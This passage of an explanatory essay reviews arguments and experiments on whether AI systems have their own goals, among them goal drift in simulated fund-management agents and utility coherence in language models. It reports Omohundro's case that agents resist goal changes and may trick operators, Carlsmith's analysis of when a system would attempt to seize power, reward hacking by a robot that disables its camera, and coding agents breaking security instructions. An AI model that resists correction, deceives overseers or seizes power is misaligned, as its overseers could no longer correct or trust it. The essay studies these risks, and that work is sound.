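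Writers mean different things by a goal of one's own. By the control standard, it doesn't matter where a goal came from. People did not choose to like sugar, for example, but they still want it. A stricter standard requires the goal to arise from within the agent rather than from its designers. An agent whose goals came from its designers could therefore meet the control standard but not the stricter one.

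### Selected for tasks rather than survival

In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2025) starts from the principle that how something is selected shapes what it becomes. Evolution selects whole animals. An animal that fails to keep itself alive leaves no more descendants, so self-preservation comes first, and mental abilities evolved because they served survival and reproduction. AI developers instead adjust a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce errors on training tasks, and they keep the designs and training methods that produce useful systems. They do not normally score a system on whether it keeps itself running.

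Drexler concludes that AI systems have "responsive agency" by default, meaning they apply their intelligence when someone gives them a task or role. Much of what an animal has to do is optional for them. Developers can copy a program, update it from outside, and start it only when they need it. A fleet of robots could share what each one learns, so the knowledge would last for years even if no single robot did. He also points out that training a system to win a game doesn't train it to want to play.

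He compares AI development to breeding dogs and cattle, which people selected for usefulness rather than for life in the wild. But selecting for usefulness can produce an urge if the urge is useful enough. A sheepdog, for example, may try to round up children in a park unasked.

The traits a process selects for are also a poor guide to what the resulting agents want. Evolution selected for reproduction, for example, but did not make people want as many descendants as possible. Even if developers never reward survival, a system might learn to protect itself if staying switched on helped it with its training tasks. Staying on makes no difference to answering a single question, but it could matter in a task that takes weeks and fails if someone shuts the system down halfway.

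Drexler accepts that AI systems can acquire goals from trial-and-error training, from text written by people with goals, from designs that maintain a goal, and from commercial pressure. He thinks these risks are easier to deal with than a drive that underlies everything a system does. In January 2026 he revised the essay and renamed it *The Resource Frame*. In the new version, he accepts explicitly that AI systems behave in goal-directed ways, and denies only that survival drives emerge by default. He argues that he needs to show only that some highly capable designs avoid dangerous agency. This is enough to refute the claim that danger is inevitable, but it is not very reassuring if companies prefer to build other designs.

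### Agents that act unasked

Many people want agents that act without waiting for a request. A language model agent is a system that uses a text-trained model to act in repeated steps. Suppose a shopkeeper tells one to keep her shelves stocked, and a timer starts it every hour. It could go on checking stock and placing orders for years. The instruction and the timer prompt it to act, as hunger and boredom prompt a person. If the agent finds a new supplier when the old one closes, it has a goal by the control standard. Boudry's idle chatbot could run on the same model.

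Harder tasks need more initiative, according to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would probably destroy humanity. In *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, on the book's website, they say that if a simple drug would cure Alzheimer's disease, a system might find it without persisting through obstacles, working out what it needed to know or running its own experiments. They think curing cancer is more likely to need a system with initiative.

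In *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, Soares argues that a system that can finish long tasks must keep returning to its target whenever something gets in the way, and that this is what wanting looks like from the outside. One critic objected that he could plan the destruction of the world without wanting to destroy it. The reply was that people can plan a thing without wanting it, but that this doesn't show they can plan without wanting anything at all. This seems right, but the planner may want only to finish the plan, in which case it would have a goal only until the task was done.

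Training can also leave a system with a goal that nobody intended. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, cites a simple agent that learned to open chests with keys but, where there were many keys, collected them and ignored the chests. It pursued this goal only while playing the game, and would otherwise have done nothing.

### Motivation from within

Some people would say that even the shopkeeper's agent has no motivation of its own. Alex Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, argues for this from the physics of computers. In a living body, small-scale random fluctuations contribute to what the whole animal does. In a digital computer, each transistor has to register a definite 0 or 1, and a fluctuation large enough to change that value is an error. Kiefer compares a program to a sign made of flaming letters, because the fire would burn just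 as well in any other shape.

Kiefer thinks living things maximize entropy, which means they vary as widely across their possible states as their structure allows. On this view, an animal's particular wants constrain a more basic tendency to vary, and that tendency explains its curiosity and its ability to change its own aims.

Researchers have also written rules that make simulated agents explore. One rule, called empowerment, tells an agent to seek situations in which its actions have the most influence over what happens next:

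I(S;A) = H(S) − H(S|A)

Here H(S) is the uncertainty about the next state, and H(S|A) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the action. Suppose a robot chooses equally often among four doors, each leading to a different room. H(S) is 2 bits and H(S|A) is 0, so the robot has 2 bits of empowerment. If every door led to a random one of the four rooms, both would be 2 bits and its empowerment would be 0. A robot following this rule would look for places where it had options and control, and would have no other goal.

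Kiefer acknowledges that rules of this kind produce exploration and seemingly goal-directed behaviour in virtual worlds. A designer can therefore give a digital agent a partial substitute for boredom. Kiefer would still deny that the agent is truly motivated, because its program only represents variation, while its hardware suppresses physical variation. But a designer can give a program as much variation as they like with a random number generator. It isn't clear why variation from heat should amount to caring about something when computed variation does not. The theory also implies that plankton are "deeply aligned" with people, which Kiefer admits shows its limits.

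More practically, Kiefer claims that a simulated agent would have no motive to change the rule by which it judges outcomes, because it would judge the change by that same rule. People can alter their own motives to some extent, for example by breaking habits or meditating. Kiefer expects an agent that cannot do this to pursue its reward in any way it can find. A cleaning robot that gets a reward whenever it sees no mess might switch off its camera. So an agent could lack motivation in Kiefer's sense and still do many things that nobody wanted.

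### Why an agent would protect its goal

Long before Kiefer, Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that agents would resist changes to their goals. Suppose someone wants to alter a book-loving agent so that it enjoys burning books. The agent judges the proposal by its present goal, foresees that its future self would destroy the books it loves, and tries to prevent the change. Omohundro expected the agent to welcome changes to the rest of its program if they helped it pursue its goal. If something stopped it from making such changes, it would try to get round the barrier, perhaps by tricking a human operator.

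Yudkowsky and Soares use a similar example in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, about an agent that wants only to make titanium cubes. To use invented numbers, suppose the agent can make 1,000 cubes as it is. If it rewrote itself to seek happiness as well, it would make only 700 but be delighted with the change. It declines because it currently wants only cubes, and the change would mean fewer of them. For the same reason, the novel-writer could refuse the pill that would make her adore her phone.

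An agent has good reason to keep a fixed goal about the future if it understands what changing that goal would do. Omohundro allowed some exceptions. An agent might have preferences about what its own goals should be, or drop part of a goal that takes up too much memory. It might also add a desire for revenge to make its threats credible.

People change their goals, but some think a capable enough agent would stop doing so. In a 2022 debate on LessWrong, one participant imagined a woman called Alice who turns into a werewolf at every full moon. Human Alice and the werewolf want different things, so human Alice has reason to chain the werewolf up, brainwash it or cure herself. The two could also agree to become a single agent with a compromise goal, which both would prefer to endlessly undoing each other's actions. Both selves think a stable goal would be better, although each would like it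 to be her own.

This works because human Alice expects to change, cares about what happens at the full moon, and can do something about it. If she cared only about a quiet evening tonight, she would gain nothing by binding her later selves.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) gives another kind of exception in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* An agent that follows a rule against lying will refuse to lie today even if that leads it to tell five lies later, so it is not trying to minimize the number of lies in the world, or even the number of its own lies. A utility function describing this agent would count only today's lies today and only tomorrow's lies tomorrow, so it would change daily, but today's agent has no reason to prevent the change. Such an agent also need not have circular preferences at any one time, and Carlsmith points out that time does not appear in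 the coherence theorems.

### Where would a fixed goal come from?

The blogger nostalgebraist, who started the 2022 debate, accepted that an agent with one fixed goal would defend it, but asked why such an agent would arise. People became far more capable than other apes without having a single goal that governs everything they do. They can use the same abilities for different purposes at different times, and they often welcome changes in what they want. An AI system that resembled people in this way might be unsure of its values and open to persuasion, whereas one with a fixed goal would resist correction.

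Some replied that goals could start out unstable and become steadier as a system learned or rewrote itself, because steadier agents have more influence on the world. This is partly right, since a novelist who changed projects every week would never finish a book. But she only needs to keep that goal until the book is done, so she has little reason to fix her goals for life.

Another reply was that a mind with constantly changing aims would still seek power and resources, because these help with almost any aim. Thorstad objects that even if power and resources are useful, it does not follow that they are worth pursuing no matter what must be sacrificed. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. An agent with several goals may hold back in the same way, provided its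 other goals give it a reason to.

It can also be hard to tell from behaviour whether an agent has a fixed goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed building systems that try to do what people want while remaining unsure what that is. Suppose such a system is 95 per cent sure that fetching a woman's coffee is worth 1 point to her, but thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that it has misunderstood and would do harm worth −100. The expected score is

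0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−100) = −4.05

so it should look for a safe way to find out more before acting. What it tries to do may change greatly as it learns, even though its underlying goal of doing what people want never changes.

### Many values for many situations

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argued in the same debate that learning normally gives a system many values that depend on the situation, because training strengthens whatever led to good results in each situation that came up. He saw no reason to look for one "true" value behind them all, either in a person or in an AI system.

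Pope thought new values can develop when the old ones give too little guidance. His example is a woman with ordinary moral views who has to choose a charity. "Don't steal" and "be nice" don't help much, so she considers utilitarianism, the view that the right act is whichever does the most good overall. It helps her compare charities, but it also applies to situations her old values already cover, and she dislikes some of what it implies there. She may then modify it, limit it to questions about charity, or reject it. Pope expected any learning system with values to go through something similar.

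If values are like this, an AI system's values could partly overlap with people's, and a small mismatch need not be disastrous. Arguments that assume a single goal usually leave no room for partial success. Pope's account also fits what we know about people, whose broad priorities stay fairly steady even though their choices depend heavily on the situation.

Reflection might still unify these values. Suppose an agent has learned separately to check medical records and restaurant menus. Its last hour on the records removes one error, whereas another hour on the menus would remove five. If all errors matter equally to it, it should move an hour from the records to the menus. If one error in a medical record matters as much as ten in a menu, it should move time from the menus to the records. Either way, it will start to behave as if it had a single goal. But if there is no fact about how the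 two kinds of error compare, thinking harder gives it no reason to change.

Pope expected that if the parts of a system representing its values were intelligent enough, they would agree on a joint policy, and the system would then act as though it had one utility function. The values that went into the agreement would still matter, because human-like ones could keep some influence. Another participant thought that the first AI systems to transform the world would probably not have a single final goal, but that sufficiently advanced ones would.

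A system that learns from a wide range of tasks seems most likely to start with many values that depend on the situation. Whether these values would last is much less clear. People show that a capable mind can keep many goals for a lifetime, but they cannot rewrite their own motives at will.

### Curiosity without the feeling

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an agent without curiosity could still look for what it needed to know, simply because the information would be useful. Decision theorists use the term "value of information" for how much better an agent expects to do if it finds something out before acting.

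Suppose a delivery robot can take a main road, which takes 30 minutes, or a bridge, which takes 20 minutes if it is open and 50 if it is closed. The two are equally likely, so the bridge takes 35 minutes on average and the robot should choose the road. If it could find out first, it would take the bridge when it was open and the road when it was not, with an average of

0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 30 = 25 minutes

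The information is worth 5 minutes, so a check that takes 2 minutes is worthwhile. The robot doesn't need to enjoy finding out.

The value of discoveries nobody could foresee is harder to estimate. A person who digs up an odd patch of soil out of curiosity might find buried treasure. Yudkowsky and Soares think an agent could learn from past cases which kinds of oddity tend to be worth investigating. It might always investigate a strange squawking in the bathroom, but check discoloured soil only when doing so took little effort. They also doubt that human curiosity is ideal, since the mathematics of lightning often bores students although it is far more useful than stories about Thor.

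They treat boredom in the same way. An agent facing a row of levers with unknown payouts should try several and then stick with the best it has found. When it should stop trying new levers depends on how much it could still gain and how much time is left. Kurzban's account of human boredom involves a similar comparison.

John Clark, replying to Drexler's essay on an email list, claimed that no mind could have a permanently fixed goal. He thought Alan Turing had proved that such a mind could get stuck in an endless loop, and he believed boredom evolved to prevent this. But Turing actually proved that no general method can tell, for every program, whether it will ever finish. An agent can cope with that by putting a time limit on each attempt, without changing its final goal.

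Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim that every AI system will make these calculations. A system rewarded for exploring early in training might develop instincts, though probably not human ones. Calculating takes time and computing power, so a rough urge to investigate might sometimes work better. Either way, information is useful only to an agent that already has a goal, so these calculations cannot give an agent its first goal.

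### Do safe motives have to be human-like?

Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce a tangle of strange drives, and think that a world arranged to satisfy them would be worthless to people. A superintelligent system with these drives would create such a world if it could take over. Carlsmith partly doubts that training will produce such strange drives. AI systems learn human concepts such as honesty early in training because they learn from human writing, whereas evolution could not give people the goal of spreading their genes when they had no concept of genes.

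He still thinks AI motives may be quite alien, but his main reply is that this might not matter. Developers need a system that follows instructions and refuses to seize power, not one they could trust to reshape the world. To do this, the system has to judge its own actions acceptably in the situations it actually meets. Image classifiers also make mistakes that no person would make, yet they can be reliable enough to use.

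Yudkowsky and Soares argue that among many complicated drives, at least one will probably be impossible to satisfy fully, so more power will always be attractive. Carlsmith replies that this attraction still has to outweigh the system's other motives. Suppose power is worth 10 to a system, a failed attempt would cost it 5, and its aversion to the acts involved is worth 3. If it has a 20 per cent chance of success, an attempt is worth

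0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 5 − 3 = −5

and it is better off doing as it was told, which we can count as 0. If success is certain, the attempt is worth 10 − 3 = 7. Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky and Soares usually assume that success is nearly certain, and he is more hopeful about systems of intermediate ability whose options people can still restrict.

This hope depends on the aversion covering the right acts. A system with a rule against lying may find a way to take power without lying, and the more routes it has, the less a list of forbidden acts will help. People will also want systems that pursue results over several years. A system that must make money legally will, other things being equal, make less than one that can break the law, so its goal will conflict with its constraints. Carlsmith, who was about to join the AI company Anthropic when he wrote the essay, called relying on smarter-than-human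 systems with alien drives "extremely dangerous", though he thought it might work.

Steven Byrnes takes almost the opposite approach in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. He studies how people's innate social and moral drives might be a starting point for designing a future brain-like AI, because people at least sometimes use their abilities for good. Nobody yet knows what code would produce such motives. Designers would also have to decide which human drives to leave out, since a system that cared about people as a friend does might also resent taking orders from them.

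## Do current AI systems have defaults and steady preferences?

Researchers can check some claims about what artificial agents would want by studying existing language model agents. These agents have default behaviours that differ between models, and some of their preferences are steady. But both depend heavily on the instructions and the form of the question. Nearly all the published experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, which developers have since replaced with more capable ones.

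### Where the behaviour comes from

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection, most of it written by people. They then train it further, for example by rewarding answers that people rate highly or successful attempts at a task. When someone uses the model, its output also depends on the text it is given, which usually includes a system prompt with standing instructions from whoever set the model up. To turn the model into an agent, a developer connects it to tools and runs it in a loop, adding each action and its result to the text before the model produces the next action.

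Training on human text could copy human defaults without copying what causes them. People who keep the pension plan they were given may be saving effort or avoiding a loss. Neither reason applies to a model, but it may still recommend keeping the plan because it has learned from text by people who kept theirs and explained why. Later training can also create defaults that people do not have. If developers reward caution, a model may be more likely than a person to advise against acting.

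When AI models choose between money now and money later, they are probably copying people. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models to choose between $1,000 now and various sums delayed by up to five years. OpenAI's GPT-4o made choices that closely fitted a hyperbolic discount curve, as people's choices often do, and fitted an exponential curve poorly. GPT-4o can't spend the money and doesn't have to wait for it, so its answers probably reflect how people write about such choices rather than any impatience of its own.

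### Agents without a task

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI without giving them a task. Whenever a model finished a response, the program started it again with a record of everything so far. The model could save notes and send messages to a human operator, who replied but did not start conversations. Each model had three runs of ten cycles.

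Szeider sorted the runs into three groups:

- **Projects (seven runs).** One agent using OpenAI's o3 outlined how ants find routes, then devised a search method in which simulated ants also mark routes to avoid. It wrote a program to test the method and found four bugs by reading through the code, which it had no way to run.
- **Experiments on itself (four runs).** An agent using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator. It read its notes instead, and then tried predicting only the type of action it would take.
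- **Philosophy about itself (seven runs).** An agent using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 began with the old puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after all its planks have been replaced, and applied it to its own identity.

Some models were very consistent. All six runs with GPT-5 and o3 produced projects, and all three with Opus 4.1 produced philosophy. Grok 4 did each of the three things once. But three runs per model is very few. Szeider also set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, at or near zero wherever he reports it, so repeated runs from the same prompt should look alike. A temperature of zero doesn't guarantee consistency, since Grok's runs differed even then, but it makes the other models' consistency less impressive.

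None of the agents asked for more abilities or tried to keep running after a run ended. This fits Drexler's view that AI systems do not develop survival drives by default, but it is weak evidence, because the program restarted the agents automatically and gave them no way to prolong a run.

The agents often wrote about their own feelings and experiences, but Szeider thinks this is most likely because they were trained on human writing. After the tenth cycle, he had every model take over each of the 18 records, including those other models had produced, and rate its own level of experience from 1 to 10. Ratings of the same record ranged from 1 to 9, depending on the model. This resembles choice blindness, in which people explain choices they did not make, and it suggests that what a model writes about itself is poor evidence of what causes its behaviour.

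Changkun Ou, a software engineer and researcher, found even more repetitive behaviour in informal trials described in *Agents (or Humans) in Goal-Directed and Goalless Environments* (2026). Ou gave agents a clean computer and told them to decide what to do. Each agent chose a goal, worked on it, and then started again from whatever it had left behind, for 42 rounds. Ou repeated the trial several times on fresh machines. Anthropic's Claude always built the Game of Life, a simulation in which cells on a grid live or die by simple rules, and OpenAI's Codex always built a to-do list app.

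Ou suggests that Codex chose the to-do list because it is the standard exercise in programming tutorials and is therefore very common in its training text. That explanation works less well for the Game of Life, which is familiar but not the most common exercise. Ou acknowledges that he used the same model versions throughout, did not control the temperature, and gave the agents a computer, which made writing code an obvious choice.

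It is unclear whether these projects were goals by the control standard. The agents kept returning to them, but each round began with the old files in view, so carrying on was the obvious thing to do. A better test would be to delete the files halfway through, or supply a finished Game of Life, and see whether the agent adapted its behaviour.

Models left to talk to each other also settle into patterns. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, a testing report published with the model in May 2025, describes conversations between two copies of the model given only an open-ended prompt. The conversations nearly always turned to consciousness, and many ended in thanks and spiritual language.

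### "Do what you want" is an instruction

Szeider's system prompt allowed each agent to do what it wanted, but also described it as "designed for continuous exploration" and said it must "proactively choose what to explore", so an agent that did nothing would have been disobeying. The prompt also mentioned cycles, lasting memories and private notes to itself, which naturally lead to writing about identity. During one run, the operator told the Gemini agent that the purpose was to observe what emerges when an agent has freedom, and then approved the agent's definition of "emergence".

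These experiments show what a language model does with a vague prompt. They can't show what it does with no prompt, because a model produces nothing until a program gives it some text and runs it. The results are still useful because working agents often receive vague instructions or finish a task early.

Small changes to the prompt can also make a large difference. In one trial, Ou added a guideline to spend about 80 per cent of the effort on improving existing work and 20 per cent on exploring. Without it, Claude kept adding shallow features to its simulation, whereas with it Claude moved on to more advanced mathematics of the same kind. If a guideline with no goal in it can change the result this much, researchers would need to try many different open-ended prompts before calling any behaviour a model's default. At least one should say that the agent is free to stop.

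### Omission bias

Models also show something like people's omission bias. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder (2025) found that language models favoured inaction in moral dilemmas more strongly than people did.

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, tested this with 218 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, a friend is able to put a badly injured deer out of its misery. In the first version he is waiting to be told, and the question is whether to have him do it. In the second he will do it unless someone stops him, and the question is whether to stop him. Inaction leaves the deer alive and suffering in the first version, but lets it die quickly in the second. A model that cares only about what happens to the deer should therefore give opposite answers:

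| Have him do it? | Stop him? | What the answers suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The deer should die |
| No | Yes | The deer should live |
| No | No | Omission bias |
| Yes | Yes | Action bias |

Across eight models, the rate of omission bias ranged from 6 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55 per cent for the smaller of two Gemma 3 models. In each of three model families, the larger model showed less omission bias. In the Qwen3.5 family, the newest in the test, the rate was 27 per cent for the smaller model and 17 per cent for the larger. Gemini 2.0 Flash also showed action bias in 23 per cent of pairs, so it was not especially consistent.

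These rates are higher than they would be for a typical set of dilemmas. Lee and colleagues began with 657 usable pairs and kept those on which a language model gave firmly opposed answers when it responded as a follower of each of five moral philosophies in turn. The eight models showed omission bias in about 30 per cent of the selected pairs on average, compared with about 17 per cent in a random sample from the full set.

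A general tendency to say "no" could also explain the double "no". Inaction is always the "no" answer in these pairs, so a model with that tendency would get the same score as one that prefers inaction. Cheung, Maier and Lieder found that most of their models did lean towards "no", whereas people did not. They also compared models with and without the later stage of training and concluded that this stage was the likely source of both biases. If so, models do not simply copy omission bias from human writing, even though it looks like a human default.

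Lee and colleagues reduced the bias by prompting models to consider moral principles before answering yes or no. This also made the answers to the two versions more consistent, but lower omission bias sometimes came with more action bias.

### Do a model's choices fit a utility function?

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether models' preferences are coherent by asking 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes. They used 500 outcomes, from receiving a kayak to a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. They asked about each pair repeatedly, swapping the order of the options, and the model had to answer "A" or "B".

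They then looked for a utility function that would reproduce the answers. Models do not always give the same answer twice, so each outcome *x* has an average utility, μ(x), and a variance, σ²(x), which measures how much its utility fluctuates. The probability that a model chooses *x* over *y* is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ turns a distance on the bell curve into a probability. Suppose a kayak has an average utility of 1, a horse has 0, and both have a variance of 0.5. The distance is 1 / √1 = 1, so the model should choose the kayak about 84 per cent of the time. A computer finds the averages and variances that best fit some of the answers, and the researchers check whether they predict the rest.

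The predictions were more accurate for larger models, which also had fewer circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Random answers would be circular for a quarter of all trios of outcomes, but the largest models' answers were circular for less than 1 per cent. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

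This is a much harder test than finding a function that fits a twitching creature's movements, because the function concerns outcomes and has to predict answers that were not used to build it. It is good evidence that the larger models' stated preferences are coherent, but weaker evidence that they have goals. Most of the answers are single letters in response to questions about imaginary events, and a model that had only learned how sensible people rank such events would also do well.

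Some of the fitted preferences were alarming. GPT-4o, for example, appeared to value one Japanese life as much as roughly ten American ones. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that this was partly because the model could not say that lives were equal. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries on two scales, only one of which included "no preference". It favoured some countries over others on the scale without that option, but chose "no preference" every time it could.

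The calculation can also turn a slight lean into a large ratio. Mazeika and colleagues described the utility of saving N lives in a country as a × ln(N) + b, where a is how much the number matters and b is how much the country does. If a is the same for two countries, the number of American lives worth one Japanese life is

e^((b for Japan − b for the United States) / a)

Suppose that a is only 0.2, because the number of lives has little effect on the model's choices, and that b is 0.46 higher for Japan. The ratio is then e^2.3, or about ten. But with the same variances as before, the model would choose one Japanese life over one American life only about 68 per cent of the time. These numbers are invented, and GPT-4o's actual preference may be stronger, but a ratio of ten to one doesn't necessarily mean that a model would consistently sacrifice nine Americans to save one Japanese person.

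Khan and colleagues found that format mattered in other ways too. They gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys, and either reversed the order of the possible answers or asked for a number instead of words. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the typical difference between countries. When the models rated job applicants' cover letters, asking them to explain their reasoning before giving a rating changed some of the ratings considerably.

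By contrast, Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's utilities hardly changed when they translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options or put the questions after long extracts of computer code. The two sets of results are compatible because all these variations kept the forced choice between two options, whereas Khan and colleagues changed how the model could answer. Many of the 500 outcomes also differ greatly in importance, so a model can rank most of them reliably even if it has no settled view on close comparisons.

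People are also fairly consistent within one format and less so across formats, as the experiments with budgets and bets showed. But averaging over the order of the options hides one kind of inconsistency in the models. If a model always picks the first option, it will choose a kayak over a horse half the time, and the method will record it as indifferent between the two.

### Do agents keep the goals they are given?

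An agent with coherent preferences may still lose track of a goal during a long task. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured this "goal drift" by having models manage a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told each agent either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Over 30 simulated quarters, news articles and emails from employees and investors pressured the agent to pursue the other goal, but none told it to change its own.

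The researchers compared each run with a baseline run without pressure:

drift = share of budget spent on the right stocks in the baseline run − share spent on them under pressure

If an agent spends 80 per cent of its budget on low-emission stocks in the baseline run and 60 per cent under pressure, its drift score is 0.2. When the prompt simply stated the goal, agents told to maximize profits scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and those told to minimize emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. The scores fell sharply when the prompt said that this was the agent's only goal and to ignore the other one. Even so, all four models, from the Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o families, drifted to some extent.

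Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *Inherited Goal Drift* with a more explicit prompt and models including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025. Apart from minor fluctuations, none of the newer models drifted under this pressure over the 30 quarters.

The models were less reliable when they took over from an agent that had already drifted from its goal. Menon and colleagues had them continue a run for ten more quarters after the older GPT-4o mini had strayed. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. Models that reason at length before answering did better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the original goal. Arike and colleagues had already found signs that agents increasingly copy the patterns in their record as it gets longer. An agent that does this resembles a person who treats past behaviour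 as a precedent, though the agent may be following behaviour that was not its own.

Both teams also tested whether an agent could pursue one aim temporarily and then return to its main goal. In Menon and colleagues' version, agents had to minimize emissions until the fund reached a set threshold, then maximize profits. After taking over from GPT-4o mini, most of the newer models recognised that the goal had changed and put new money into profitable stocks, but failed to sell the stocks already held. Arike and colleagues call this drift through inaction. It resembles status quo bias but may come from copying the earlier behaviour in the record. Unclear instructions can also play a part, since GPT-5 mini kept to its goal much better in a related test when the prompt specified that the budget included existing holdings.

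In another test, Menon and colleagues rewrote the system prompt after 15 quarters, changing the goal from profits to emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profits, although the version of Sonnet that reasons before answering usually switched. The models that kept the old goal may not have detected the change in the prompt. That would differ from the goal defence Omohundro predicted, in which an agent compares its future under each goal before resisting the change.

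Drift also depends on which goal the agent has. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) describes tests in which agents wrote software under an instruction that favoured one value over another, such as efficiency over security. The agents were much more likely to break instructions that went against security or privacy than instructions that protected them. This suggests that they have some lasting preferences from training that can override the goal in the prompt.

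### Consistent errors and scattered ones

When a model does something its developers did not intend, it may be pursuing the wrong goal or just behaving erratically. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to separate the two by giving models the same task many times and splitting their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average result is from the right one, and variance is how much the results differ from each other. Suppose three agents have to keep a room at 20°C:

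| What the agent does | Average | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Share due to variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always sets 23°C | 23 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0% |
| Sets 17°C or 23°C equally often | 20 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| Sets 20°C or 26°C equally often | 23 | 9 | 9 | 18 | 50% |

The first agent behaves as if it had the wrong goal, but the second agent's errors don't suggest that it is aiming for any particular temperature. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence".

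The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. Harder questions need more reasoning, but this only partly explains the pattern. Among attempts at the same question, the longer ones were more erratic than the shorter ones, though about equally accurate.

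On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones. But on the hardest questions, their errors tended to be more scattered, though this trend was noisy. Combining several attempts reduced the scatter, as did letting the models reason for longer overall.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They point out that a language model does not start out as an optimizer, so developers have to train it to act like one. This is a reason to doubt that a single fixed goal will appear automatically as models improve, but the forecast extrapolates far from tests of 2025 models on questions with known answers.

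The measure also doesn't capture the size of the consistent errors. If a model's total error falls from 10 to 2 while the share due to variance rises from 50 to 80 per cent, its consistent error falls from 5 to 0.4. If the total instead stayed at 10, the same rise would leave a consistent error of 2, which could be serious if it meant the model was pursuing something harmful.

An agent whose errors are scattered may still have a goal. A driver who wants to reach the coast but has no map may take a different wrong turn on every trip. If we scored each turn separately, she would look erratic, even though she wants to reach the same place every time.
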